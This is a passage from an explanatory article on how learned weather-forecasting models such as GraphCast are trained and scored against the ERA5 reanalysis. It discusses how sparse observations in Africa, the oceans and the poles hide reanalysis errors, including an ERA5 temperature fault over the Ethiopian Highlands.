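# What data-sparse regions reveal about out-of-distribution failures of learned forecasting models

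## How learned weather models are trained and scored

A learned weather model predicts how the weather will change using a program fitted to past data. Older, physics-based models calculate the change from the equations of fluid flow and heat. Learned models began to rival the best physics-based forecasts in 2022, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs one every day. Most learned models were trained on the same archive, ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, and researchers mostly score them against ERA5 too.

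ERA5 holds a value for every place and hour, but instruments were few over the poles, the open oceans and much of the Global South, so a physics-based model filled the gaps. A learned model can therefore agree closely with ERA5 in these data-sparse regions and still miss the actual weather. Researchers study whether this happens, how large the errors are, and how to detect them.

### From observations to ERA5

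A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves physical equations forward in time across them. It uses approximate formulas for processes that the boxes cannot resolve, such as cloud physics. Learned models are usually compared with ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), whose high-resolution version, HRES, has boxes about 9 km across. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 further forecasts from slightly altered starting states, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

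Forecasts depend heavily on the starting state because small errors in it grow. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that forecasts for the middle latitudes remain useful for about ten days, that the theoretical limit is about fifteen, and that about half of the five-day difference would have to come from better starting states.

No network of instruments measures the whole atmosphere, so forecasters estimate its state by data assimilation, a procedure that blends observations with a short earlier forecast. In ERA5 it works in twelve-hour windows, as Hersbach, Bell and colleagues explain in *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (2020). The system first runs a short forecast, the background forecast, which starts from the previous window's analysis at a point nine hours into that window. It then calculates what each instrument would have read if the background were exactly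 right, and compares those figures with the actual readings. Finally it adjusts the state at the start of the window to find the best compromise, which is the state $x$ that minimizes

$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_b)^{T}B^{-1}(x-x_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{T}R^{-1}d, \qquad d = y - H(x),$$

plus a further term for instrument biases. Here $x_b$ is the background, $y$ the observations, and $H$ the calculation that turns a model state into simulated readings. The matrices $B$ and $R$ hold the expected errors of the background and of the observations. The result is the analysis, a gridded estimate of the weather.

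A single thermometer makes the mechanism plain. With error variances $\sigma_b^2$ for the background and $\sigma_o^2$ for the reading, the minimum lies at

$$x_a = x_b + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}\,(y-x_b).$$

If the background gives 20 °C, the thermometer reads 24 °C and the variances are equal, the analysis is 22 °C. Without the thermometer, the second term of $J$ vanishes and the analysis stays at 20 °C, whatever the true temperature. In practice, few places go entirely uncorrected, because the matrix $B$ spreads each correction to neighbouring places and related variables, and the next background forecast carries it downwind. An ERA5 value over land with no observations is therefore usually model output adjusted by corrections from far away.

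A reanalysis applies one fixed assimilation system to decades of old observations. ERA5 uses the IFS version that ECMWF ran in 2016, on a 31 km grid. It used about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and about 24 million a day by January 2019, with satellite measurements of radiation the largest and fastest-growing part. To estimate ERA5's uncertainty, ECMWF also ran the assimilation as a ten-member ensemble at lower resolution. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues show in *Global reanalysis* that the ensemble's spread depends strongly on observations. In 1971 the spread was small over the Northern Hemisphere. By 1980, after satellites arrived, it had shrunk in the south, and by 2018 it was small almost everywhere. But all ten members share one underlying model, so a systematic bias in that model would not necessarily widen the spread.

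Observations constrain some variables in ERA5 far better than others. Over the sea, ERA5 does not correct the two-metre air temperature, so the analysis equals the background. ECMWF chose this design to keep land stations from distorting offshore values. ERA5 takes in rain-rate data only from a radar-and-gauge product for the United States, starting in 2009. Everywhere else, the model's physics produces the rain from a state that other observations have corrected. ECMWF has begun a successor, ERA6, on a 14 km grid, but Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect the first release towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*).

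### Training

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example of how a network learns from this archive. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a neural network that takes two weather states, the present one and the one six hours earlier, and returns the state six hours ahead. Each state has 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 grid points: six variables such as temperature, wind and humidity at 37 pressure levels, and five variables at the surface. That makes about 236 million values. The network predicts the change $\hat{Y}^t$ over six hours and adds it to the current state:

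$$\hat{X}^{t+1} = X^t + \hat{Y}^t, \qquad \hat{Y}^t \text{ computed from } X^t \text{ and } X^{t-1}.$$

The network takes its own six-hour prediction as input to predict the state at twelve hours, and forty of these six-hour steps make a ten-day forecast.

Training adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters until its output matches ERA5 as closely as possible. The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|\,T\,|G|}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in G} a_i \sum_{j\in J} w_j\,s_j\,e_{dkij}^2 .$$

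The sums run over a batch $D$ of starting dates, the $T$ forecast steps, the grid points $G$, and the variables and levels $J$. The error $e$ is the forecast minus the ERA5 value. The factor $s_j$ puts the variables on a common scale by dividing by the variance of their six-hour changes. The designers chose the weights $w_j$, giving two-metre temperature a weight of 1 and rain a weight of 0.1. The factor $a_i$ is the area of the grid cell. For the first 300,000 updates, Lam and colleagues scored a single forecast step. Over the next 11,000, they lengthened the forecast from two steps to twelve, or three days. For the test on 2018 data, they used a version trained on data from 1979 to 2017.

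The formula does not account for how many observations lie behind each ERA5 target value or how tightly they constrain it, so a square kilometre of the Congo basin counts as much as one in Bavaria. Lam and colleagues are open about this simplification. They use separate symbols for the true state of the atmosphere, which nobody observes, and the record of it, but they treat ERA5 as "ground truth" for training and evaluation.

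Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, call the result a "model-of-a-model" dependency, in which the learned model inherits the biases of the physics-based model that produced its training data. That risk follows from the setup. They also argue that data-dense regions drive the optimization, so training neglects sparse ones. This second claim seems inconsistent with the loss above, since ERA5 supplies a target at every point and regions are weighted only by area. Training can still favor some regions, because the scale $s_j$ is the same across the globe. Places where a variable changes more from step to step tend to produce larger squared errors, so they influence the fit more.

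### Scoring

WeatherBench 2 is a public benchmark that researchers at Google and ECMWF built so that everyone would score forecasts in the same way. Rasp and colleagues start forecasts twice a day through 2020, average everything onto a 1.5° grid, and compute for each variable and each lead time $l$ the root mean square error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_l=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,i,j} w_i\,\big(f_{tlij}-o_{tij}\big)^2},\qquad w_i=\frac{A_i}{\bar A},\qquad A_i=\sin\beta_i-\sin\alpha_i .$$

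In this formula, $f$ is the forecast and $o$ the reference data, $t$ indexes dates, $i$ and $j$ index rows of latitude and columns of longitude, and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum. The latitudes $\beta_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the northern and southern edges of row $i$, so $A_i$ is proportional to the area of a cell in that row, and $\bar A$ is the average of $A_i$ over all rows. The weight $w_i$ accounts for the way cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Cells north of 60° N make up a sixth of the grid but cover only 6.7% of the Earth's surface.

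A global average also obscures large regional errors. Suppose a model's error is 1 unit everywhere except north of 60° N, where it is 2. The global RMSE is then $\sqrt{0.933\times 1+0.067\times 4}\approx 1.10$, so doubling the error in the Arctic raises the global RMSE by about 10%. WeatherBench 2 offers regional scores on its website for this reason among others, though the results in the paper are global.

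In those results, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other learned models compared well with HRES. For the first three to six days, they also had smaller errors than the average of the IFS ensemble, which is hard to beat on RMSE. HRES did best on rain, however, under a score that sorts days into dry, light and heavy. Squared error partly explains these results because it favors blurred forecasts. When several outcomes are possible, their average minimizes the expected error, even if that average is not weather that could occur. In its own tests, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time. Those combinations did not include rain because Lam and colleagues considered ERA5's rainfall too biased to serve as a reference.

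Both studies scored each system against its own reference data, using ERA5 for the learned models and ECMWF's operational analysis for HRES. They did this for fairness, because HRES starts from the operational analysis and would show an error against ERA5 at hour zero, before it had forecast anything. But a model generally scores best against its own analysis, as Lam and colleagues point out, and neither set of scores measures error against weather observations.

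In WeatherBench 2, the errors of the learned models relative to HRES rise and fall in a six-hour zig-zag, which Rasp and colleagues trace to ERA5's assimilation windows. A forecast from 00 to 06 UTC stays inside one window, so to match ERA5 a network only has to imitate the 2016 version of the IFS, the physics-based model used to produce it. By 12 UTC the target lies in the next window, where new observations have shifted the record, so it is harder to match. Some of the learned models' accuracy at short lead times therefore comes from imitating the IFS.

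Starting from ERA5 can also give a model an advantage, because ERA5's state for 00 UTC uses observations from up to nine hours later, while a live forecast can use only those from up to three hours later. This advantage improved GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5%, and Lam and colleagues avoided it by starting forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast scored about as well when they started from operational analyses, so the advantage does not explain their success.

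Rasp and colleagues defend ERA5 as the reference for most variables because it covers the whole globe at all hours. They judge it good for pressure patterns and for temperature and wind aloft, but weaker near the surface, and they call its rainfall a "placeholder" for better data. Weather stations are an alternative, but they are unevenly spread and vary in quality. Scoring against them also introduces representativeness error, because a station measures a point and a model gives the average of a grid box.

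By 2026 learned models were in routine use. ECMWF's AIFS has run as an operational ensemble alongside the IFS since July 2025. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), it produces forecasts ten times faster than the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The study also found that statistical post-processing, which corrects raw forecasts using past errors, greatly narrowed the gap in skill between the two. The remaining significant differences were mostly at short lead times, where the IFS was better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that learned ensembles outperformed the IFS ensemble on extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat. Models fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses still outperformed it when scored against station data. On many measures, learned models now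 at least match the best physics-based ones. However, studies still rely on ERA5. For example, *ExtremePhysBench* (November 2026) started six learned models from ERA5 and scored them against it.

### Where observations are thin

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, has set a minimum standard for its members' observing stations, called the Global Basic Observing Network. WMO describes the standard spacing as 200 km between surface stations on land and 500 km between upper-air stations, which launch weather balloons. Of WMO's 193 members, 65 meet the surface standard and about 32 meet the upper-air standard, according to NewsNext's *Data gaps hinder AI's disaster forecasting potential* (2026), a report on a briefing before the COP31 climate conference.

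Africa has the least dense weather station network of any continent. Its density of WMO-standard stations is an eighth of the recommended level, and Germany has more reporting surface stations than the whole continent, according to the earth science magazine Eos (2025). Chad delivered 3% of the required surface reports in October 2024. Existing stations cluster in towns and along roads. Africa also has less than a third of the stations it once had, which matters for a training set that reaches back decades. In Rwanda, the number of active stations fell from more than 50 to fewer than 10 around the 1994 genocide and took nearly 15 years to recover, and new stations cannot supply ERA5 with the observations missing from those years.

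Weather observations are also sparse in poor and small countries elsewhere. SOFF (2026), a UN fund that pays for weather stations, reports that 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required upper-air stations in small island states and least developed countries report to standard. It finds seven surface stations reporting across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states. In the Pacific, the Global Climate Observing System received 246 of the 480 monthly reports (51%) due from 40 stations between April 2025 and March 2026 (GCOS, 2026).

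IMarEST (2026), a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, reports that weather prediction receives 15 times fewer data points from the sea than from land, and observations from ships and drifting buoys are declining. WMO's *The Global Ocean Observing System 2025 Status Report released* counts about 10,000 in-situ platforms. Nearly 4,000 of these are Argo floats, robots that drift with the currents and profile the water below the surface. Their profiles provide only indirect information about the air above, and ERA5 has no ocean model that could use them. Argo coverage is also sparser towards the poles. NOAA's *U.S. Argo Data Assembly Center (DAC) Monthly Metrics Report* (2026) lists 55,522 profiles from latitudes above 60°, compared with a total of 1.9 million profile files.

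Surface data are sparse over oceans, deserts and polar regions, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026), but satellites make up for much of the shortage. ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes some 60 million available to the IFS, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments, according to the same report. Satellites measure radiation that carries information on temperature and humidity through the depth of the atmosphere. They also provide wind estimates, inferred from moving clouds and, at the sea surface, from radar.

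Satellites measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity must be calculated. In ERA5, this calculation starts from the background forecast. ERA5 also estimates the biases of satellite instruments during assimilation. Anchor observations, which are used without bias correction, help keep those estimates from drifting towards the model's own errors. Many of them come from balloons and surface stations, so a wrong bias correction should be harder to detect far from these sources. Observations still constrain the upper air over a remote ocean or desert fairly well, but rain and the air near the ground depend much more on the model.

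### Three senses of "out-of-distribution"

"Out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data. In weather forecasting, the weather, the place or the reference data can be out-of-distribution, and a test of one gives little information about the others.

Weather is out-of-distribution when it is rare or absent in the training years, as with a record heatwave, an exceptionally strong cyclone or a warmer climate. It can occur even over the best-observed city in Europe, where ERA5 is an excellent reference. A global average score tends to hide a model's failures on such weather because rare events contribute few terms to it. Rasp and colleagues also warn that their single test year is too short for judging extremes.

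A region is out-of-distribution in a looser sense when its training target is mostly model output. Central Africa is in-distribution by the usual statistical definition, because it appears in ERA5 as often as central Europe. But where observations are sparse, the network learns more about how the 2016 version of the IFS behaved than about how the atmosphere behaved. Its score there could even be better than elsewhere, because fewer new observations interrupt the pattern it has to reproduce. The zig-zag in the WeatherBench 2 curves is a small example of the same effect.

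The third sense concerns the gap between the training target and the real weather. Write $f$ for the forecast, $o$ for the ERA5 value and $z$ for the true state. Then

$$f - z = (f - o) + (o - z).$$

The standard RMSE measures only the first bracket. A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would score zero, and its entire error would be the second bracket. The brackets can also partly cancel, so a forecast that departs from ERA5 can be closer to the truth but score worse than one that matches it. ERA5 differs from the truth even in well-observed countries, for instance in valleys too narrow for its 31 km grid. Over data-sparse regions the differences are likely to be larger, and there are fewer instruments to measure them. A failure on new conditions that the standard score does not show is a hidden generalization failure. To find one, researchers need measurements of $z$ that are independent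 of ERA5, and they need to know how far ERA5 is from the truth.

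## Errors in the reanalysis where observations are thin

ERA5 is most likely to be wrong and hardest to check where observations are sparse, because the same observations are needed to correct its errors and to detect them. These regions include tropical Africa, Antarctica (where the concern is mainly ERA5's winds) and the Southern Ocean. Users cannot see this problem in the archive, because a grid value based on fifty nearby stations looks the same as one that the model supplied. Mozaffari and colleagues write that such "maps without gaps" create an illusion of uniform quality.

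A sparse network also gives each report more influence. In Bavaria, many good thermometers close by help offset the error from a faulty one, but in a region with a few dozen stations little offsets it, and assimilation can spread the error over hundreds of kilometres.

### How errors in ERA5 affect a model's score

With $f$ again for the forecast, $o$ for the ERA5 value and $z$ for the true state, squaring $f-z=(f-o)+(o-z)$ and averaging over many cases (the overbars) gives

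$$\overline{(f-z)^2}=\overline{(f-o)^2}+\overline{(o-z)^2}+2\,\overline{(f-o)(o-z)} .$$

The left side is what a forecaster wants to know. The first term on the right is the square of the usual RMSE against ERA5, and the second is ERA5's own mean squared error. The last term is twice the covariance between the two, if both average to zero. Rearranging for the score gives

$$\overline{(f-o)^2}=\overline{(f-z)^2}+\overline{(o-z)^2}-2\,\overline{(f-z)(o-z)} .$$

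Because the last term is subtracted, a forecast that tends to err in the same direction as ERA5 gets a lower RMSE.

Suppose ERA5 has an error of 2.0 K at some remote place, where all errors are root mean squares. Model A differs from ERA5 by 1.0 K, and this difference is independent of ERA5's error, so Model A's true error is $\sqrt{1.0^2+2.0^2}\approx 2.24$ K. Model B is more accurate, with a true error of 1.5 K that is independent of ERA5's. But its error measured against ERA5 is $\sqrt{1.5^2+2.0^2}=2.5$ K, compared with 1.0 K for Model A.

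| | RMSE against ERA5 | True RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 K | 2.24 K |
| Model B | 2.5 K | 1.5 K |

Model A scores much better than model B against ERA5 but is the worse forecast. The ranking is reversed because model A's true error has a correlation of 0.89 with ERA5's error, while model B's is uncorrelated with it. If both models' errors were independent of ERA5's, ERA5's error would add the same 4.0 K² to each squared score, and the better model would still rank first.

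The example also shows why this problem is more serious in sparse regions. If model B's true error stays at 1.5 K and ERA5 is wrong by 2.0 K, model A scores better despite being less accurate whenever it departs from ERA5 by less than 2.5 K. If ERA5 is wrong by only 0.5 K, as it might be in a well-observed country, this happens only when A's departure is between about 1.41 and 1.58 K. In that range the two models are almost equally accurate, so choosing the wrong one matters little.

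Real models fall between these extremes. A forecast inherits the errors of the analysis it starts from, and these take time to fade. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023), a review of physics-based forecasting, notes that errors in forecasts a few hours ahead correlate positively with errors in the analysis, which makes the forecasts look more skilful than they are. Scoring against another centre's analysis may remove the correlation, but that analysis may be less accurate and its grid may not match. Learned models have another source of shared error, because training pulls them towards ERA5's values, including any errors that recur predictably.

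### A false warm signal in the Ethiopian Highlands

In one case from Ethiopia, ERA5 was wrong and the learned model was closer to the truth. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, set out to study GraphCast's errors at very short lead times. They ran a six-hour forecast from ERA5 every six hours from January 2014 to the end of 2016, and subtracted ERA5's two-metre temperature from the forecast's. One recurring pattern in the error maps stood out, over the Ethiopian Highlands at 06 UTC.

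Around Addis Ababa, GraphCast and ERA5 agreed on most mornings. On some, such as 23 and 25 January 2016, GraphCast was up to 5 K colder over an area about 1,000 km across, roughly centred on the city. Christensen and colleagues counted a morning as an error event if GraphCast averaged more than 1.5 K colder than ERA5 over a box six degrees on a side. Such events occurred on 7.2% of dates in 2014–16, and an ordinary evaluation against ERA5 would have counted all of them as GraphCast errors.

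The time series suggested that the error was in ERA5, not GraphCast. ERA5's temperature jumped on those mornings, while GraphCast's forecasts changed smoothly. In ECMWF's operational system, the analysis also jumped, while the background forecast behaved like GraphCast. The jumps could still have been brief, real weather that appears in observations but that both forecasting models miss. To test this, Christensen and colleagues compared ERA5's cloud, rain, evaporation, radiation and humidity on days with and without events, and found no significant differences. Temperatures at the ground surface and higher in the atmosphere did not jump, and it makes no physical sense for the air at two metres to warm by several degrees over such an area while the ground below and the air above stay unchanged.

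Three of the co-authors, who work at ECMWF, found the cause in how ERA5 estimates two-metre temperature. The main assimilation does not correct this variable directly. A separate and simpler procedure, two-dimensional optimal interpolation, combines station reports with the background forecast every six hours. At each station it adjusts the report for the difference in altitude between the station and the model's smoothed terrain, then subtracts the background. It discards the report if the difference exceeds 7.5 °C. The correction at a grid point $p$ is a weighted sum of the differences $\Delta X_i$ at the 50 nearest stations,

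$$\Delta X_p=\sum_{i=1}^{50}W_i\,\Delta X_i ,$$

with weights that depend on distance, on a scale of 300 km, and on the assumed errors of the background (1.5 K) and the reports (2 K).

A cluster of Ethiopian stations often sends no report at 06 UTC (9 a.m. local time) but does report at 09 UTC (noon). The procedure accepts reports from up to three hours before or after the analysis time but has a background forecast only for 06 UTC, so it compares a noon reading with a morning forecast. Many of these stations also report at 03 UTC, but when two reports are equally distant in time, the procedure uses the later one, so the resulting error is always warm.

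The 7.5 °C limit usually catches the mismatch, because the highlands warm quickly between nine and noon, but on days with a smaller rise the noon reading passes the check. In a simplified calculation, the assumed errors give one isolated station a weight of $1.5^2/(1.5^2+2^2)=0.36$, so a report 7 K above the background would raise the analysis by about 2.5 K. Five stations at the same spot, each 7 K too warm, would together have a weight of $1.5^2/(1.5^2+2^2/5)\approx 0.74$ and raise it by about 5 K. The procedure gives the five readings more weight because it assumes that the stations err independently, but here the readings agreed because the stations shared the same fault.

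Only 20 to 30 reports typically constrain the whole region, which is about 700 km on each side. To find 50 stations for a grid point there, the procedure has to search far from that point, and a few reports can shift the estimates over a very large area. Christensen and colleagues concluded that the errors began with gaps in the reports over time and that the sparse network let them spread. They had at first thought the spatial sparsity was the cause.

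The fault appears in data from as early as 1980, but its frequency varies. Events occurred at 06 UTC on 8.0% of dates in 1980, 3.6% in 1990, 0.5% in 2000 and 2.7% in 2010. The error maps for the earlier years also contain many unexplained features outside Ethiopia, which Christensen and colleagues suggest investigating. To fix the fault, they propose comparing each report with a background forecast for the hour of the reading, as the main assimilation already does, and using readings from before and after the analysis time equally. A more thorough fix, now in development, would have the main assimilation handle two-metre temperature.

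They also recommend comparing learned forecasts with ERA5 as a quick way to find such faults. This works for intermittent errors. If ERA5 were 3 K too warm over the highlands every morning, GraphCast would have learned to predict the warm values, and its forecasts would match ERA5 with no error visible on the map. The Ethiopian fault was detectable because it occurred on fewer than one morning in ten.

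### Whether GraphCast absorbed the error

GraphCast's training data contained these morning errors throughout. Its loss function also gives two-metre temperature as much weight as all 37 levels of an upper-air variable combined, so training strongly pushed the network to match it. Christensen and colleagues tested for two kinds of damage. They deliberately chose test years from within the training period to see how GraphCast handled data it had been trained on.

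One test excluded all the error events and checked whether GraphCast's forecasts were too warm on the remaining mornings. A network that cannot predict when a false jump will occur can reduce its expected squared error by forecasting slightly too warm every day. The average bias over the Ethiopian box was +0.14 K, at the 98.8th percentile of about 186,000 randomly placed land boxes of the same size. This is a significant warm bias at the 5% level. But GraphCast tends to be slightly too cold over land at that hour, and a cold bias of 0.14 K would have been unremarkable. Other parts of Africa had biases of similar size.

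The small measured bias is about what simple averaging would produce, so it does not show that GraphCast learned to recognize the fault. If the jumps were typically 3 K and occurred on 4.4% of mornings, the mean of the five sampled periods, a network that could not predict them would minimize its squared error by forecasting about 0.13 K too warm. At the 2014–16 rate of 7.2%, the bias would be 0.22 K.

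The other test gives better evidence that GraphCast gives the fault little weight. Christensen and colleagues compared forecasts for 12 UTC that started from a faulty 06 UTC state with forecasts that started from a sound one. The average bias was -0.15 K after faulty starts and -0.045 K after sound ones. A false warming of about 3 K in the starting state was thus followed, six hours later, by a bias only about 0.1 K colder. The faulty start may not explain all of this difference, because events are more likely on days with a smaller daily temperature range, so the two groups of forecasts cover somewhat different weather.

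Christensen and colleagues conclude that GraphCast "largely ignored the error" but responded to it slightly. They see a hint that the network detects when the two-metre temperature is inconsistent with the air above. The second test fits that reading, but it would also fit a network that gives little weight to the two-metre temperature of its starting state because the temperature of the air above already predicts the next value well.

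GraphCast's resistance to the fault worsens its score. Its departures of 3 K from ERA5 on 7.2% of mornings add about 0.65 K² to the mean squared error, as much as a constant error of 0.8 K would. A model that reproduced ERA5's false jumps would avoid this penalty and rank higher, for the same reason that model A beat model B.

### ERA5's own estimate of its uncertainty

The spread of ERA5's ten-member ensemble, which is the standard deviation among its members, could in principle show which values are doubtful. The members differ by small random changes that represent errors in the observations and the model. Good observations pull the members back towards the same state, so the spread stays larger where observations are few.

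According to ECMWF's documentation, the spread shows which places and periods are less certain than others, but its size in kelvin is not the size of the likely error. Except for sea surface temperature, it also covers only random errors, not systematic ones. In *Isolating flow-dependent uncertainty in ensemble reanalysis data*, Schoeller and Pfahl (2026) attribute much of the spread's day-to-day variation over Europe and the North Atlantic to the uncertainty assigned to instruments, especially where the air is moist, and less to the forecasting model than researchers usually assume. A referee suggested another possible explanation, that as better observations reduced the uncertainty in large weather systems, the remaining spread may have come to depend more on small-scale moist processes, which are hard to predict in any case.

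Christensen and colleagues checked the spread against the Ethiopian errors. They had no independent record of the true temperature, so they used GraphCast's forecast as a stand-in, reasoning that ERA5's error accounts for most of the difference between the two in the worst cases. They sorted all dates in 2014–16 by spread into ten equal groups and compared each group's average spread with its RMSE. At Addis Ababa, the error rose with the spread, but the spread was only about half as large as the error. At Nairobi, outside the affected region, the two showed no clear relationship.

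The factor of two is approximate, because on ordinary days much of the difference between GraphCast and ERA5 is GraphCast's own error. The comparison is clearer when the dates are grouped by error. In the tenth of dates with the largest errors, the RMSE was 3.0 K and the spread was 0.51 K, compared with a spread of about 0.45 K in the other groups. The false jumps therefore raised the spread by little more than a tenth, and it was still only about a sixth of the RMSE.

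The ensemble's design explains much of this. Its random changes represent noise in the readings and in the model, but the Ethiopian error comes from the procedure, which compares a noon report with a morning forecast in every member. The small rise in spread may come from mornings when the report is close to the 7.5 °C limit, so some members accept it and others reject it.

Christensen and colleagues recommend using the spread to give doubtful ERA5 values less weight in training and scoring. Few developers of learned models do so, and WeatherBench does not include the spread. The proposal makes sense for random errors in thinly observed regions, but it would have helped little in the Ethiopian case. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared spread, a common choice, would have cut the weight of the worst mornings by only about 22% relative to the rest.

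The ensemble spread is even less able to reveal errors that persist for years. According to ECMWF's documentation, ERA5 used incorrect snow observations in central Asia until the effects became noticeable in 2021. ECMWF corrected the data from September of that year, but earlier years may still contain the fault. It mainly affected snow depth and soil moisture, and to a lesser extent two-metre temperature. In the Amazon, Mozaffari and colleagues cite findings that ERA5's fixed land-use maps miss the effects of deforestation, so it understates the climate changes that ground stations record. They also cite work in which reanalyses show drying in the southern and central Amazon that observational records do not. All ten ensemble members use the same land-use maps, so the spread would not reveal an error in them.

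### Rainfall in tropical Africa

ERA5's rainfall totals come from short forecasts started from the analysis, as *An improved estimate of daily precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis* (2023) explains. These forecasts begin at 06 and 18 UTC each day, and the public archive uses their first twelve hours. ERA5 does not use African rain gauges to produce the totals, so the gauges provide an independent check.

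ERA5's largest rainfall errors are in the tropics. Lavers and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring*, compared ERA5 with daily readings from 5,637 stations between 2001 and 2020. Random errors were smallest outside the tropics in winter. They grew there in summer, though generally not to the tropical level. The observing network in Europe or North America is much the same in July as in January, but the kind of rain changes. Winter rain comes mostly from large weather systems that a 31 km grid can represent, while summer and tropical rain often falls from thunderstorms smaller than a grid box, which the model can only approximate. Sparse observations are therefore only part of the reason for ERA5's poor rainfall estimates in tropical Africa.

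In East Africa, ERA5 produces a fairly reasonable daily rainfall total, but as frequent drizzle rather than the short, heavy bursts that independent gauges record. *Evaluating Rainfall Timing and Volume of Gridded Precipitation Products* (2026) used data from 2018 to 2024 from 117 stations of the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda and Burundi. At 4 p.m., the wettest time of day on average, ERA5 had rain above 0.1 mm per hour on 35% of days, while the gauges recorded it on fewer than 7%. When it rained in ERA5, the average rate at any hour of the day rarely exceeded 1.1 mm per hour, while the gauges averaged 4 to 5 mm per hour at some hours. Over the whole day, ERA5 produced 80% as much rain as the gauges recorded.

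Part of this contrast is representativeness error. A thunderstorm may soak one corner of a grid box and leave a gauge in another corner dry, so the box average shows rain more often than any single point in it, but the rain is lighter. *Bridging the scale gap* (Pillosu, Hewson and colleagues, 2026) compared modelled rainfall on several grids with 20 years of gauge records worldwide and found that finer grids generally matched the gauges better. A statistical correction that converts ERA5's grid averages into likely values at a point greatly improved the match in many regions. The East African data are consistent with this. IMERG, a satellite product with pixels about 10 km across, had afternoon rain on up to 22% of days, between the gauges' 7% and ERA5's 35%. The gap between the gauges and ERA5 therefore overstates how often ERA5 produces drizzle by mistake.

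Grid size explains less of ERA5's errors in timing. The East African study grouped stations by the time of day when rain usually peaks, and at 59 of the 117 stations ERA5's peak fell into a different group from the gauge's. In the mountains of Uganda and Rwanda, where gauges show a peak around seven in the evening, ERA5 mostly put it at about four in the afternoon. It also missed a night-time peak in Uganda. ERA5 produced less than half of the measured rain across the stations where gauges peaked in the evening, and 21% too much across those where they peaked in the early afternoon. The overall figure of 80% combines these opposite errors, much as a global RMSE averages over regions.

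Satellite estimates are the usual alternative to gauges, but whether they beat ERA5 depends on the place and the measure. In *Evaluation of ERA5 and CHIRPS rainfall estimates against observations across Ethiopia*, Ahmed, Buizza and colleagues (2024) compared the two products with gauge data, using 167 gauges and 38 years of data. CHIRPS, which combines satellite images with gauge readings, generally outperformed ERA5, most clearly at high altitude, and detected heavy rain better. Both did worse in the lowlands, where Ahmed and colleagues suspect that few gauges feed into such products. The comparison may favour CHIRPS, since some of the test gauges could have contributed to it. In the East African study, ERA5 detected rainy days slightly better than CHIRPS. IMERG detected them best but captured only 75% of the gauges' total rain, less than ERA5.

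Rain gauges also have faults, including blocked funnels, wrong time stamps and a tendency to catch too little rain. Pillosu and colleagues screened their records for implausible values and checked suspicious ones against a separate gauge-based product. They used that product instead of ERA5 to keep the test independent, since discarding gauge readings because they disagree with ERA5 would remove some of the evidence against ERA5 before the comparison began.

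The Congo Basin lacks gauges for even this kind of check. *Assessing the Reliability of Satellite and Reanalysis Estimates of Rainfall* (Nicholson and Klotter, 2021) compared satellite products and five reanalyses, including ERA5, in the Congo Basin and around Lake Victoria. The accessible archives held four stations in the Congo study area at the start of the study period, all on its western edge, and none by the end. Nicholson and Klotter found that the reanalyses had little relationship with either observed rainfall or the satellite estimates, and advised against using them to assess rainfall in these regions. An earlier study they cite found that reanalyses did reproduce main features of rainfall in central equatorial Africa, such as the seasonal cycle, but differed widely on amounts.

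The satellite products also disagreed over the Congo, because they rely on rain gauges for calibration and the region has few. Their estimates were much closer over the land that drains into Lake Victoria, where gauges are plentiful. Most of the Congo estimates must be wrong, since they differ so widely, but there are too few gauges to tell which, or by how much. A learned model's rainfall score there therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference.

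More observations would help, but simulations suggest that they would improve rain forecasts less than forecasts of other variables. Froidevaux (2025), in *Sensitivity of precipitation forecasts in tropical Africa to available observations*, fed simulated balloon soundings from networks of different density into a physics-based model and ran forecasts for September 2022. Denser networks cut the RMSE of pressure, temperature, moisture and wind by up to 30% at short lead times. Rain forecasts in tropical Africa typically improved by 1 to 3%, and by up to 30% for heavy rain. The improvements in Europe were much larger. Froidevaux attributes the remaining errors in tropical Africa largely to the model's treatment of thunderstorms and other small-scale processes. The soundings came from ERA5, so the experiment could not measure how much real balloons would correct ERA5's errors.

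## Scores against reanalysis, split by region and income

Forecasters can compute a separate score for each country, climate zone or income group from data they already hold. This is called stratified evaluation, or disaggregated evaluation in research on algorithmic fairness, and each group is a stratum. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the standard procedure, which is to sort the test cases into groups and compute the score within each one.

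Splitting scores by region and income shows where learned weather models depart most from reanalysis. One study finds larger errors in rich countries, and another finds that a learned model improves most on a physics-based model in rich, densely populated areas. Both can be true, because a learned model can have larger errors in a region and still improve more on the physics-based model there.

### Area and variability in a global average

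A region's influence on the global RMSE depends on its area and on the size of its errors. If errors in a region with area share $a$ grow from the same size as elsewhere to $k$ times that size, the global RMSE rises by the factor

$$\sqrt{1+a\,(k^2-1)} .$$

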